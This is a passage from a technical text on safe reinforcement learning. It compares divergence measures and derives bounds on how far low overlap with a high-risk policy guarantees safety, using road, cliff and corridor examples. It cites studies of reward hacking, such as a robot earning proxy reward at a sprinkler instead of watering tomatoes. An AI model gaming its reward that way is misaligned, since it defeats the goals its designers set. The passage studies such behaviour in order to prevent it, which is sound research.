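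Neural-network policies rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, so in practice it matters how fast each divergence grows as that probability approaches zero. If the high-risk policy flashes with probability $10^{-12}$, the learner's KL divergence is only about 0.0004, because the logarithm grows slowly and the learner seldom visits the pair. The learner's chi-squared divergence is about 19,800, against 100 for the safe driver. A requirement on chi-squared would therefore rate the learner, a near-copy of the high-risk policy, as much safer than the safe driver. KL is harder to exploit this way, but it is still possible in a continuous action space, where the log-density of an unusual action can easily be minus several thousand.

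Putting the high-risk policy first reverses the loophole, because the divergence is then infinite if the learner skips even one pair that the high-risk policy visits. This gives a sensible answer for the safe driver, since the skipped pairs include the ditch. But if the high-risk policy were the one that occasionally flashed its headlights, a learner that never flashed them would also have an infinite divergence, even if it drove into the ditch just as often.

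The standard inequalities show the same asymmetry. By Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, an *upper* limit of 0.02 on KL keeps total variation to at most 0.1, which is why KL works for trust regions. Sason and Verdú note that no general inequality bounds KL above in terms of total variation, because two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL divergence is arbitrarily large. If there are finitely many state-action pairs and the high-risk policy visits each with probability at least $q_{\min}$, then $\mathrm{KL}\le 4\,\mathrm{TV}^2/q_{\min}$. But if $q_{\min}$ is one in a million, a KL divergence of 5, more than the safe driver's, guarantees only that total variation is at least about 0.001.

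Bounded measures give usable guarantees. The smaller of two nonnegative numbers never exceeds the square root of their product, so the overlap $O$ never exceeds the Bhattacharyya coefficient $B$, and keeping $B$ below 0.1 keeps overlap below 0.1. The reverse bound, $B\le\sqrt{O(2-O)}$, is looser and allows $B$ to be as high as 0.14 when overlap is 0.01. For Jensen-Shannon, convexity gives $\mathrm{JS}\le\mathrm{TV}\cdot\log 2$, so a value of at least $0.9\log 2\approx0.62$ guarantees an overlap of at most 0.1. A designer who wants low overlap can therefore constrain any of these measures, with slightly different strictness, but a large KL or chi-squared divergence doesn't guarantee low overlap.

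### Distance after separation

Bounded measures have a drawback: they barely change once the distributions are far apart. Suppose two drivers' positions across a wide road follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one metre. The overlap is 0.046 when the centres are 4 metres apart, 0.0027 at 6 metres, and less than one in a million at 10 metres. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) illustrates the same flattening for Jensen-Shannon divergence, which settles near $\log 2$ as two such curves move apart. KL divergence equals half the squared gap in this example, so it keeps rising, from 18 at 6 metres to 50 at 10.

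The *Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance, takes the geometry into account. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(d_\pi,d_H) = \min_{J}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim J}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,y),$$

where $J$ ranges over all ways of pairing a point $x$ from one occupancy with a point $y$ from the other. It runs from zero to the largest distance between any two points. For disjoint distributions it can have any positive value in that range. For the two bell curves it is simply the gap between the centres. On the road, if the ditch is 3 metres away and actions don't count, the Wasserstein distance from the high-risk policy is 1.4 metres for the learner and 2.9 for the safe driver.

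*Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which made the Wasserstein distance popular for training image generators, uses two parallel line segments as its test case. At any nonzero gap between the segments, total variation is 1, Jensen-Shannon is at its maximum and KL is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance equals the gap. An image generator starts far from the data and has to move towards it, so a measure that stays constant gives it no gradient to train on. A learner under a separation constraint moves away from the high-risk policy's occupancy, and by the time the overlap measure is constant, the constraint already holds. *Generalization through Diversity* (2023) applies the Wasserstein distance to occupancies for the same reason *Wasserstein GAN* applies it to images, because it remains informative and differentiable when the distributions are disjoint.

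Total variation is 1 whenever two distributions are disjoint, however close their states are. A learner whose states are a centimetre from the high-risk policy's therefore gets the same score as one a kilometre away, so the score provides no safety margin. In a continuous state space, the two policies may also be disjoint from the start. Two cars that go off the same cliff along lines a centimetre apart share no exact states, so their total variation is 1 even though they behave almost identically. The distributions therefore need some smoothing before they are compared. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) includes a simple version, which divides each state dimension into ten equal bins, counts visits and computes the total variation. It avoids KL because so many bins are empty. Counting joint bins soon becomes impractical, since six dimensions already make a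 million, so methods for larger tasks estimate the difference between the distributions with a trained classifier.

Requiring a minimum Wasserstein distance $W$ between two distributions does not ensure that they overlap little. Gibbs and Su cite an example in which one distribution sits entirely at zero and the other puts probability $1/n$ at a distance of $n$ and the rest at zero. $W$ is 1 for every $n$, although the overlap is 0.999 for $n=1000$. A learner could likewise meet the required distance through rare, very long excursions while spending nearly all its time in the same states and actions as the high-risk policy. Capping the distance between any two points prevents this, since total variation is at least $W$ divided by the largest distance. Using the Wasserstein distance also requires choosing how to scale differences in position against differences in speed, and how far braking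 is from steering.

### Comparing actions instead of occupancies

All of these measures can also compare two policies' *action* distributions in each state, averaged over a set of states. This is much easier to compute because both networks output their action probabilities directly, whereas estimating an occupancy requires running the policy.

On the road, the action comparison is

$$\text{learner: } \tfrac12\big(|0.99-0.5|+|0.01-0.5|\big)=0.49,\qquad \text{safe driver: } \tfrac12\big(|1-0.5|+|0-0.5|\big)=0.50.$$

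The two drivers are almost equally far from the high-risk policy in action distance, but the total variation distance between their occupancy and that of the high-risk policy is 0.49 for the learner and 0.99 for the safe driver. A constraint that required an action distance of at least 0.49 would admit both, even though the learner has a 63% chance of being in the ditch within 100 steps and the safe driver has none.

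The average depends on which states are included. Over the learner's own states, counting the ditch as zero because only one action is possible there, the averages are 0.25 for the learner and 0.50 for the safe driver. These values separate the two only because the average already uses their occupancies. Over the high-risk policy's states, which are nearly all ditch, the averages are 0.0097 and 0.0099.

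The discount factor affects how much small differences in action can add up. The total variation between two occupancies can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation between the policies' actions, or 100 times here. The learner and the safe driver differ by 0.01 on the road, where the learner spends half its time, so the average difference is 0.005. Their occupancies differ by 0.50, the maximum possible for that average. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same 1% chance of swerving would put 91% of the learner's occupancy in the ditch.

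Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general version of this for learners that must stay close to a safe policy. However small the permitted KL divergence between action distributions, there is a task in which some policy within the limit loses almost the entire possible range of return. The task can also be chosen so that every optimal policy is arbitrarily far from the safe one. In such a task, no limit on action divergence can both prevent such losses and allow improvement. In their example, which resembles the road and ditch with the reward reversed, an agent waits in one state without reward until it takes a particular action, then stays in a rewarding state forever.

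The paper's simulated examples show the same pattern. In a small grid world, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but its proxy reward also increases when it stands at a sprinkler. The policy that exploits the sprinkler is closer to the safe policy than the desired policy is when measured by action KL, but farther when measured by occupancy, because the safe and desired policies both spend most of their time watering. In a diabetes simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step eventually leaves patients with glucose far outside the healthy range.

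Large differences in action can also have no consequences. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, describe a simulated football team in which one idle player stands in the backfield choosing actions at random. The team's strategy is unchanged, but action-based measures rate it as very different. They also compare three routes across a five-by-five grid, two that zigzag along the diagonal and one that follows the edge. Action KL is infinite, and one version of action Jensen-Shannon is $\log 2$, whether the comparison is between the two diagonal routes or between a diagonal route and the edge route. The earth mover's distance is 5.7 between the two diagonal routes and 11.3 between a diagonal route and the edge route. Plain occupancy measures can't show which of two routes is nearer to a third when neither shares any cells with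 it apart from the start and finish.

Fu and colleagues then applied this difference by training football policies one after another, requiring each to stay at least a set distance from all the earlier ones. This constraint also enforces separation, but from ordinary policies instead of a dangerous one. Each run produced four policies, and the researchers counted how many used distinct passing routes.

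| Scenario | State distance | Action cross-entropy | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Counter-attack | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Corner | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Under an action-based constraint, the learner often switched to other actions that had the same effect in the game, so it played almost the same way as before. In the corner scenario, it found fewer strategies than unconstrained training from different random seeds. With only three runs per entry and standard deviations of up to 0.8, the smaller differences may be noise, but the corner result is what one would expect from the case of the idle player.

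Laidlaw and colleagues point out that comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancies when a chatbot answers a single prompt. The chatbot makes just one decision, with the whole response as its action, and its policy doesn't affect which prompt it sees. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as language models act over many turns or use tools.

### States alone or states with actions

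An occupancy comparison can still include or ignore actions. The state-only version adds up the shares of all actions in each state before comparing. Adding shares together can only hide differences, so state-only total variation is never larger than the state-action version. For KL, a derivation in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) gives the exact relationship:

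$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(d_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,d_H(s,a)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(d_\pi(s)\,\|\,d_H(s)\big) + \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_H(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The last term is the average action divergence over the learner's states. For the careless learner, the decomposition is $1.61 = 1.29 + 0.32$. The action term is about a fifth of the total, so a method that compared only actions would miss the rest.

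In the road example, the state-only total variation from the high-risk policy is 0.48 for the learner and 0.98 for the safe driver, almost the same as with actions included. But where actions have no effect, a learner can increase its state-action total variation without becoming safer. Suppose a driver in the ditch can either honk the horn or stay silent, and the high-risk policy always stays silent. A learner that drives exactly like the high-risk policy but honks whenever it is in the ditch has a state-action total variation of 0.98 from it, close to the safe driver's 0.99. The state-only total variation for this learner is correctly zero.

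Ignoring actions has the opposite weakness. A driver who texts on an empty road and one who doesn't may pass through exactly the same positions and speeds until something goes wrong. If the cost is attached to texting itself, a state-only measure can't distinguish the two drivers. Laidlaw and colleagues extend their main guarantee to state-only occupancies, but only when the reward does not depend on the action.

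They also tested the three kinds of comparison by training a learner on a flawed proxy reward and penalising it for moving away from a base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for each chi-squared penalty at its best strength. Higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Actions | States | States and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 |
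| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −54.7 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 |

Comparing both states and actions worked best in three of the four tasks. Comparing states alone worked best for pandemic control but barely beat the base policy in traffic, where comparing actions did much better. Comparing actions alone failed to improve on the base policy in two tasks. These learners were penalized for departing from a policy, so they had no incentive to add irrelevant actions. A learner penalized for resembling a high-risk policy could lower its penalty by adding such actions without becoming safer, so the ranking may not carry over to that setting.

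### Overlap between successive policies

In *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?*, Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) use "overlap" to mean the overlap between a policy and its previous version during training, not the overlap between two occupancy distributions. They replace the KL limit on each training step with one based on the Bhattacharyya coefficient between the two policies. They argue that KL limits the average change but can still allow a few actions to become far more likely than before, which destabilises training.

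Their method uses the square root of the ratio between new and old action probabilities,

$$q(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\,[q] = \sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s)\sum_a\sqrt{\pi(a\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The average of $q$ over data from the old policy is therefore the average Bhattacharyya coefficient, so no further estimation is needed. For small steps, one minus this coefficient is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so the two kinds of trust region have the same shape and differ only for larger steps. Trivedi and colleagues built two algorithms on this coefficient. BTRPO subtracts a penalty proportional to $(1-q)^2$, which averages to twice the difference between one and the coefficient. BPPO follows PPO but clips $q$ instead of the ratio.

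BPPO averaged 1,877.5 across six simulated robot tasks with nine runs each, compared with 1,405.0 for PPO, 1,314.0 for BTRPO and 1,137.2 for TRPO. Each task's score is the mean of the middle half of the runs. BPPO was best on five of the six tasks, and the humanoid and a two-legged walker account for about two thirds of its average lead over PPO. On a second set of five control tasks, BPPO and PPO scored almost the same, at 396.10 and 395.83. On four procedurally generated games with three runs each, TRPO was best on two, BPPO was best on one, and BPPO and PPO tied on the fourth. BTRPO did worse than TRPO on the humanoid and was erratic in the games, which Trivedi and colleagues attribute to its fixed penalty strength.

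Some of BPPO's gain may come from its looser limit on the probability ratio. Clipping $q$ to within 0.2 of one lets the ratio range from 0.64 to 1.44, while PPO's usual clipping at the same setting allows 0.8 to 1.2. Trivedi and colleagues varied the settings of all the methods, but the effect of a looser limit is hard to separate from that of a better-shaped one.

BPPO and BTRPO provide no evidence about avoiding danger, because they keep overlap with the previous policy *high*, compare actions instead of occupancies, and involve neither a cost nor an unsafe policy. If the previous policy is unsafe, high overlap with it preserves the unsafe behaviour. Their estimate is also hard to apply to occupancies, because it would need the density ratio $d_\pi/d_H$, which no network outputs directly. Trivedi and colleagues also assume that the two policies share enough of their actions for the ratios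 to be reliable, but a separation constraint pushes the learner towards the region where that assumption fails.

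## What low overlap with a high-risk policy proves about safety

A learner can have no overlap with a high-risk policy and still crash on every trip. Low overlap limits the danger only if the high-risk policy visits the hazards that the learner might visit, whereas closeness to a safe policy limits the danger without that condition.

### Closeness to a safe policy

Suppose every cost lies between 0 and 1, and write $C(\pi)=(1-\gamma)J_c(\pi)$ for a policy's average cost under its occupancy. For any two policies,

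$$|C(\pi)-C(\pi')| = \Big|\sum_{s,a}\big(d_\pi(s,a)-d_{\pi'}(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a)\Big| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(d_\pi,d_{\pi'}).$$

Both occupancies sum to one, so the total excess on the pairs that $\pi$ visits more often than $\pi'$ equals the total shortfall on the remaining pairs. Each of these totals is the total variation. The average costs of the two policies differ most when every pair in the first group has cost 1 and every other pair has cost 0, and the difference then equals the total variation. If a safe policy never incurs cost, a learner within 0.02 of it in total variation has an average cost of at most 0.02, which is a discounted total of at most 2 when $\gamma=0.99$.

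Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for rewards, but their bound uses the summed absolute difference, which is twice the total variation. They also show that for any two policies, some reward function makes the returns differ by at least half that sum. Total variation therefore gives the tightest possible bound when only the range of the costs is known. Staying close to a safe policy is useful when nobody can write down the true reward. If every reward-hacking policy scores more than some amount below the safe policy, limiting the summed difference from the safe policy to that amount rules them all out.

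The same reasoning applies to successive policies during training. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) uses the total variation between the old and new occupancies to bound how much reward and cost change at each update. The proof uses the fact that two distributions over states never move further apart when both pass through the same dynamics. But the changes can add up, so fifty updates that each shift the occupancy by 0.02 can take a learner from perfectly safe to always unsafe.

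A learner can also stay safe without matching how often a safe policy visits each state-action pair. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner visit any pair within the range of some safe demonstrations, with any frequency. If all those pairs are harmless, a learner that stays among them incurs no cost, however far its occupancy is from the demonstrators'. The set of allowed pairs has to be estimated from data, but Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ideal policy will with high probability still make no unsafe visits. The guarantee does not strictly cover the trained policy, because that policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

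### Distance from an unsafe policy

With the high-risk policy in place of the safe one, the inequality gives

$$C(\pi_H)-\mathrm{TV} \;\le\; C(\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi_H)+\mathrm{TV}.$$

The upper limit gets weaker as the learner moves away. Once the total variation reaches $1-C(\pi_H)$, it allows any cost at all.

The lower limit is more informative. Since total variation is one minus overlap, the limit implies that overlap is at most $1-C(\pi_H)+C(\pi)$. In the road-and-ditch example, the high-risk policy spends 99% of its time swerving or in the ditch. If those pairs cost 1 each, any driver with an average cost of 0.02 or less must have an overlap of 0.03 or less. So low overlap with a policy that is nearly always unsafe is necessary for safety, but not sufficient. If the high-risk policy is mostly harmless, low overlap isn't necessary. For example, the reward-seeker at the crossing has an average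 cost of only 0.04, and the careful driver shares 83% of its occupancy.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained learners to stay away from a reward-hacking policy, although they measured reward instead of cost. This removed most of the damage but did not make the learners as good as an ordinary, reasonable base policy. In the glucose simulator, the median true reward was −599,000 for the hacking policy, −93,000 for the learners and −72,600 for the base policy. In the pandemic simulator, the corresponding figures were −29.6, −14.2 and −12.3, though the runs varied by more than the gap between the learners and the base policy.

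### The coverage bound

Low overlap with a high-risk policy limits danger if that policy covers the hazards. The bound below, its extensions and the three examples that test it are original derivations, not published results.

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe pairs, and call the learner's total occupancy on them, $d_\pi(U)$, its *unsafe share*. Suppose that on every unsafe pair the high-risk policy's occupancy is at least $k$ times the learner's. The smaller of the two is then at least $\min(1,k)$ times the learner's. Overlap sums the smaller values over all pairs, so it is at least as large as the sum over unsafe pairs alone:

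$$O \;\ge\; \sum_{(s,a)\in U}\min\big(d_\pi(s,a),d_H(s,a)\big) \;\ge\; \min(1,k)\,d_\pi(U), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_\pi(U)\;\le\;\frac{O}{\min(1,k)}.$$

With an overlap of 0.02 and $k=0.5$, the unsafe share is at most 0.04. If no state-action pair has a cost above 1, the average cost is also at most 0.04. Raising $k$ above 1 doesn't tighten these bounds, because the overlap on a pair can't exceed the learner's share of it.

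Usually some unsafe pairs will fail the condition. Call that set $N$. The argument still works for the rest, and the learner's share of the uncovered pairs becomes a separate term:

$$d_\pi(U)\;\le\;\frac{O}{\min(1,k)}+d_\pi(N).$$

Overlap does not bound the second term. We can choose $k$ freely, but lowering it only moves pairs from the second term to the first and weakens the guarantee there. At $k=0.1$, an overlap of 0.02 caps the covered part at 0.2.

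The bound can be tight. In the road-and-ditch example, the high-risk policy visits both unsafe pairs about twice as often as the careless learner does, so $k$ is above 1 and the bound equals the overlap, 0.512. The learner's true unsafe share is 0.503. The small difference comes from staying on the road, a harmless action that both policies take.

The proof doesn't require $d_H$ to come from a policy, so it also works for recordings filtered to keep only the crashes. At the crossing, the speeding learner has an overlap of 0.23 with the crashed runs. Speeding and wreckage make up 0.13 of the learner's occupancy, and the other 0.10 of the overlap comes from the street that everyone drives along.

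The abstract of *Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports per-update bounds on the worst-case loss of safety and on constraint satisfaction, but mentions no coverage condition. Such bounds can come from the trust region alone, in which case coverage would not matter, but a bound based only on low overlap would need coverage.

### How much coverage is possible

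The condition is awkward because $k$ depends on the learner's occupancy, which the bound is supposed to control. One way around this is to require the condition to hold for every policy the learner could become.

Research on learning from recorded data already uses such a condition. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) describes *concentrability*, the largest ratio of a policy's occupancy to the data distribution, taken over all policies and state-action pairs. If we consider only unsafe pairs and use $d_H$ as the data distribution, $k$ is one divided by this ratio. The paper defines occupancy separately for each time step, but the same ratio can be defined for discounted occupancies.

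Xie and colleagues then ask how good the best possible data distribution could be. They prove that its concentrability equals a sum over all pairs, in which each pair counts for the highest probability with which any policy can reach it. (With several time steps, the step with the largest sum counts.) The easy half of their argument carries over to unsafe pairs. If $d_H$ is at least $k$ times the maximum on each pair, adding up both sides gives

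$$k \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sum_{(s,a)\in U}\max_\pi d_\pi(s,a)},$$

because $d_H$ can't sum to more than one. Suppose there are 100 separate hazards and a policy could spend all its time in any one of them. Then $k$ is at most 0.01, and an overlap limit of 0.02 proves nothing. Whatever the high-risk policy does, it spends at most 1% of its time in at least one of the hazards, and a learner that is always there meets the limit.

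A large number of possible states or observations is less of a problem. A driver with a camera can see an enormous number of images, but Xie and colleagues prove that this does not worsen the best achievable coverage, as long as each image identifies the underlying state. They also prove that adding things the driver can't influence, such as the weather, does not worsen it. These results are about the best distribution, though, and a particular high-risk policy may give much worse coverage. For example, a policy that crashes only in the rain gives no coverage of crashes in sunshine.

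A less demanding approach measures $k$ for the current policy and relies on the trust region to keep the next policy similar, as *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* does for its memory of unsafe states. This is reasonable for one update, but the coverage would need repeated checks throughout training.

### A second hazard

Suppose a car starts at a fork. Turning left takes it off one cliff, turning right takes it off another, and going straight is safe. The car then stays wherever it ends up. The discount factor is 0.99, and both turns and the bottoms of both cliffs count as unsafe.

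If the high-risk policy always turns left and the learner always turns right, they share no state-action pairs, so their overlap is zero. But there is a cliff on each side, so the learner's unsafe share is 1, all of it in the uncovered term $d_\pi(N)$. Tightening the limit can't help, because zero overlap already satisfies every limit. The constraint may even have pushed the learner from one cliff to the other.

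SafeDICE, a method that learns from unsafe demonstrations, exceeded its cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks, which Seo and colleagues attribute to gaps like this.

The best repair is to find the missing hazards and add a high-risk policy for each. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) describes a systematic search. For each state and time step, its algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It trains a set of policies on this reward and makes them choose actions at random in the target state. It then collects data by picking policies at random from all the sets.

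Jin and colleagues prove that the resulting mix covers every state that some policy can reach with at least a chosen probability $\delta$. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ time steps, no policy visits a state-action pair in such a state more than $2SAH$ times as often as the mix does. This guarantee applies to every policy, but it is weak. For 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, the factor is 40,000, so capping the unsafe share at 0.01 would require an overlap below one in four million, which no practical number of sample runs could confirm. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) offers the same kind of guarantee from a single exploration policy, using a sequence of artificial rewards to steer that policy towards pairs it has rarely visited.

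The search can safely skip states that are very hard to reach. If every policy has at most probability $\delta$ of being in a state at each step, that state makes up at most $\delta$ of any policy's occupancy. A thousand such states with $\delta=0.00001$ together add at most 0.01 to the uncovered term.

A bigger difficulty is that the search also covers safe states, and a learner told to avoid every state it covers would have none left to visit. The search has to target only unsafe states, so someone must be able to recognise them. A designer who can tell whether any given state is unsafe could use an ordinary cost limit instead. Separation is more useful when people can recognise bad behaviour but can't say exactly which moments make it bad.

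Any search for high-risk policies will miss some hazards, and only closeness to a safe policy limits the learner's exposure to those. Suppose a designer requires low overlap with the known high-risk policies and also requires the learner's occupancy to be within 0.1 in total variation of the occupancy of a policy that never incurs cost. The second requirement alone caps the unsafe share of the learner's occupancy at 0.1, including hazards that the known policies miss. Low overlap therefore adds nothing to the worst-case guarantee, though it can still help with the hazards that the known policies cover.

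### Two cliffs

Using one high-risk policy that turns left half the time and right half the time doesn't fix the problem at the fork, because averaging reduces the weight on each hazard, as it did for the wall and the crossing. A learner that always turns left falls off a cliff on every trip, yet its overlap with the mixed policy is only 0.5.

| Learner | Unsafe share | Overlap with the even mix | Overlap with "always left" | Overlap with "always right" | Sum of the last two |
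|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always right | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left or right, evenly | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The coverage bound handles this correctly. For the learner that always turns left, $k=0.5$, so the cap is $0.5/0.5=1$, which is the learner's true unsafe share. How much the mix weakens the constraint depends on the overlap limit. A learner that turns left with probability $q$, and otherwise goes straight on, has an overlap of $q$ when $q$ is at most 0.5, and 0.5 when $q$ is higher. A limit of 0.02 therefore allows a left turn on at most 2% of trips, while a limit of 0.5 allows one on every trip.

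The tight limit works because, on any pair where the high-risk policy's share exceeds the overlap, the smaller of the two shares must be the learner's. The learner's total share of all such unsafe pairs therefore can't exceed the overlap, and this requires no assumption about $k$. This protection disappears as the number of hazards grows. With fifty cliffs instead of two, an evenly split high-risk policy gives each cliff 2% of its occupancy, so a learner that always drives off the same cliff satisfies a limit of 0.02. In a continuous state space, where every exact pair has a share close to zero, the argument hardly ever applies unless someone first groups similar pairs.

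Weighting pairs by cost doesn't help here, since both cliffs are equally bad. It is better to keep the high-risk policies separate and limit the sum of the learner's overlaps with them, which in this example equals the unsafe share. Two separate limits of 0.6 would still admit the learner in the last row of the table.

More generally, a set of policies can cover each hazard about as well as any learner could visit it. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) defines such a set for exploration. In an *$\epsilon$-policy cover*, some policy in the set reaches each state with a probability within $\epsilon$ of the highest possible. Suppose the high-risk policies do the same for the discounted share of every unsafe pair. On each one, the overlap with the best-placed policy is at least the learner's share minus $\epsilon$. Adding these up over all $|U|$ unsafe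 pairs gives

$$d_\pi(U)\;\le\;\sum_i O_i+\epsilon\,|U|,$$

where $O_i$ is the overlap with the $i$-th high-risk policy. This avoids the factor of $1/k$, but any harmless behaviour that the learner shares with all the high-risk policies counts once for each of them, which makes the next problem worse.

### A shared corridor

Now put a corridor before the fork. It takes 50 steps to drive through, is perfectly safe and allows only one action at each step. Every driver has to use it, so every pair of policies shares at least

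$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.395$$

of its occupancy. The driver that goes straight on has an overlap of 0.395 with a policy that always turns left, even though it never does anything dangerous. No learner can satisfy a limit of 0.02, or any other limit below 0.395. The size of the problem depends heavily on the discount factor. The corridor takes up about 5% of the occupancy at $\gamma=0.999$ and 99.5% at $\gamma=0.9$.

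If the driver could also sound the horn in the corridor, honking would make the limit achievable. As in the ditch example, it would lower the overlap without making the learner safer, and the learner could then use up the allowance at the fork.

Raising the limit to 0.415 covers the corridor and leaves 0.02 for overlap elsewhere. The learner can then turn left on about 3% of trips, because the time after the corridor makes up only 60.5% of the learner's occupancy. This works if the corridor's share is known exactly. But if an estimate of the overlap is 0.02 too low, the learner can spend twice as long in danger as intended, and if it is 0.02 too high, even a perfectly safe learner is at the limit.

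The best fix is to exclude the corridor when measuring the overlap. The coverage bound still holds, because its proof uses only the overlap on unsafe pairs, and the corridor contains none. A limit of 0.02 on the remaining overlap is achievable. For this high-risk policy, that limit caps the unsafe share at 0.02, apart from right turns, which the high-risk policy doesn't cover.

In a real task nobody hands the designer a list of harmless states. Weighting each pair by its cost removes them automatically. With the weighted overlap $O_c=\sum c(s,a)\min(d_\pi(s,a),d_H(s,a))$, the same proof gives

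$$C(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{O_c}{\min(1,k)}+\sum_{(s,a)\in N}d_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

which limits the average cost directly. However, like a memory of costly states, it leaves out the speeding at the crossing. Weighting by expected future cost under the high-risk policy would bring speeding back in. It would bring the corridor back too, since a driver heading for the cliff has a high expected cost all the way there.

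Comparing bad behaviour with good behaviour avoids this. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, train a policy from good and bad demonstrations, plus a larger unlabelled set. Their objective is the KL divergence from the good occupancy $d_G$ minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the bad occupancy $d_B$. When $\alpha=1$, the terms that depend on the learner's own density cancel, and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

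$$\Psi(s,a)=\log\frac{d_G(s,a)}{d_B(s,a)}.$$

Good and bad drivers spend equal time in the corridor, so the reward there is $\log 1=0$ and the corridor has no effect. At the fork, going straight earns a positive reward and turning left earns a negative one, without anyone labeling individual states.

The ratio is less reliable for state-action pairs that neither group visits much. If a pair's share is one in a million among good drivers and one in a billion among bad drivers, the reward is about 6.9. A common pair that good drivers visit three times as often as bad ones gets a reward of only 1.1. A learner could therefore be drawn to places with almost no evidence either way, including an undiscovered second hazard. The method also needs examples of good driving. If safe examples exist, the designer could also require the learned policy to stay close to them, which would cap the harm from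 hazards nobody has found.

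## Why a separation constraint is harder to optimise than a cost limit

Staying close to a safe policy is also the easier requirement to optimise. Suppose two occupancies $d_1$ and $d_2$ are each within 0.1 of a reference occupancy $d_R$ in total variation. For any weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big((1-\lambda)d_1+\lambda d_2,\;d_R\big)\;\le\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{TV}(d_1,d_R)+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(d_2,d_R)\;\le\;0.1,$$

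so every mixture of the two is within 0.1 as well. The occupancies near $d_R$ therefore form a convex set, and the same holds for KL and every other f-divergence. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lists a ball around an expert's occupancy among the constraints its framework covers. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) notes that the KL divergence from an expert's occupancy is convex in the learner's occupancy, though generally not in its policy.

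A separation constraint allows only occupancies outside a ball around the high-risk policy's occupancy, $d_H$. Two occupancies can be far from $d_H$ on opposite sides, yet have a mixture that equals $d_H$.

### Two isolated points

Take the fork with a cliff on each side and close the road straight ahead. The learner turns left with probability $q$ and right otherwise, and the high-risk policy turns each way half the time. Their overlap is

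$$O(q)=\min(q,\tfrac12)+\min(1-q,\tfrac12)=\tfrac12+\min(q,\,1-q).$$

A limit of 0.5 allows only $q=0$ and $q=1$, so the feasible set is two isolated points. Both drivers go off a cliff, so the example illustrates only the shape of the set, not safety. A limit of 0.6 expands the points into two short intervals, $q\le0.1$ and $q\ge0.9$, with a wide gap between them.

The gap appears when the high-risk policy lies between policies that the learner could adopt, which is likely when the high-risk policy combines several kinds of dangerous behaviour. If it always turned left instead, the overlap would be $q$, and any limit would leave a single interval with no gap.

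When there is a gap between the allowed policies, the result of training depends on where the learner starts. Suppose turning right earns more and the overlap limit is 0.6. A learner that starts at $q=0.05$ reaches the best policy, $q=0$. One that starts at $q=0.95$ improves until $q=0.9$ and then stops, because a small further decrease in $q$ would break the limit. An untrained network might start near $q=0.5$, where the overlap is 1 and falls equally fast in both directions, so noise in the first few batches could decide which side it ends on.

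*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when every policy with the highest return breaks a cost limit, the best permitted policy sits exactly at the limit. The stuck learner at $q=0.9$ also sits exactly at its limit, so its position doesn't show that it is stuck. Under a cost limit, convexity means that an occupancy with no improving direction left is the best one overall, but under a separation constraint it may only be the best in its own piece of the permitted set.

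### Multipliers and the duality gap

Many CMDP algorithms replace the cost limit with a penalty. They maximise the *Lagrangian*, $J_r-\lambda(J_c-\ell)$, and raise the *multiplier* $\lambda$ when cost is over the limit and lower it when cost is under. For any $\lambda\ge0$, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best return within the limit. The lowest of these maxima is the *dual* value, and the *duality gap* is the amount by which it exceeds that best return. If there is a gap, the penalised problem is not equivalent to the constrained problem the designer posed.

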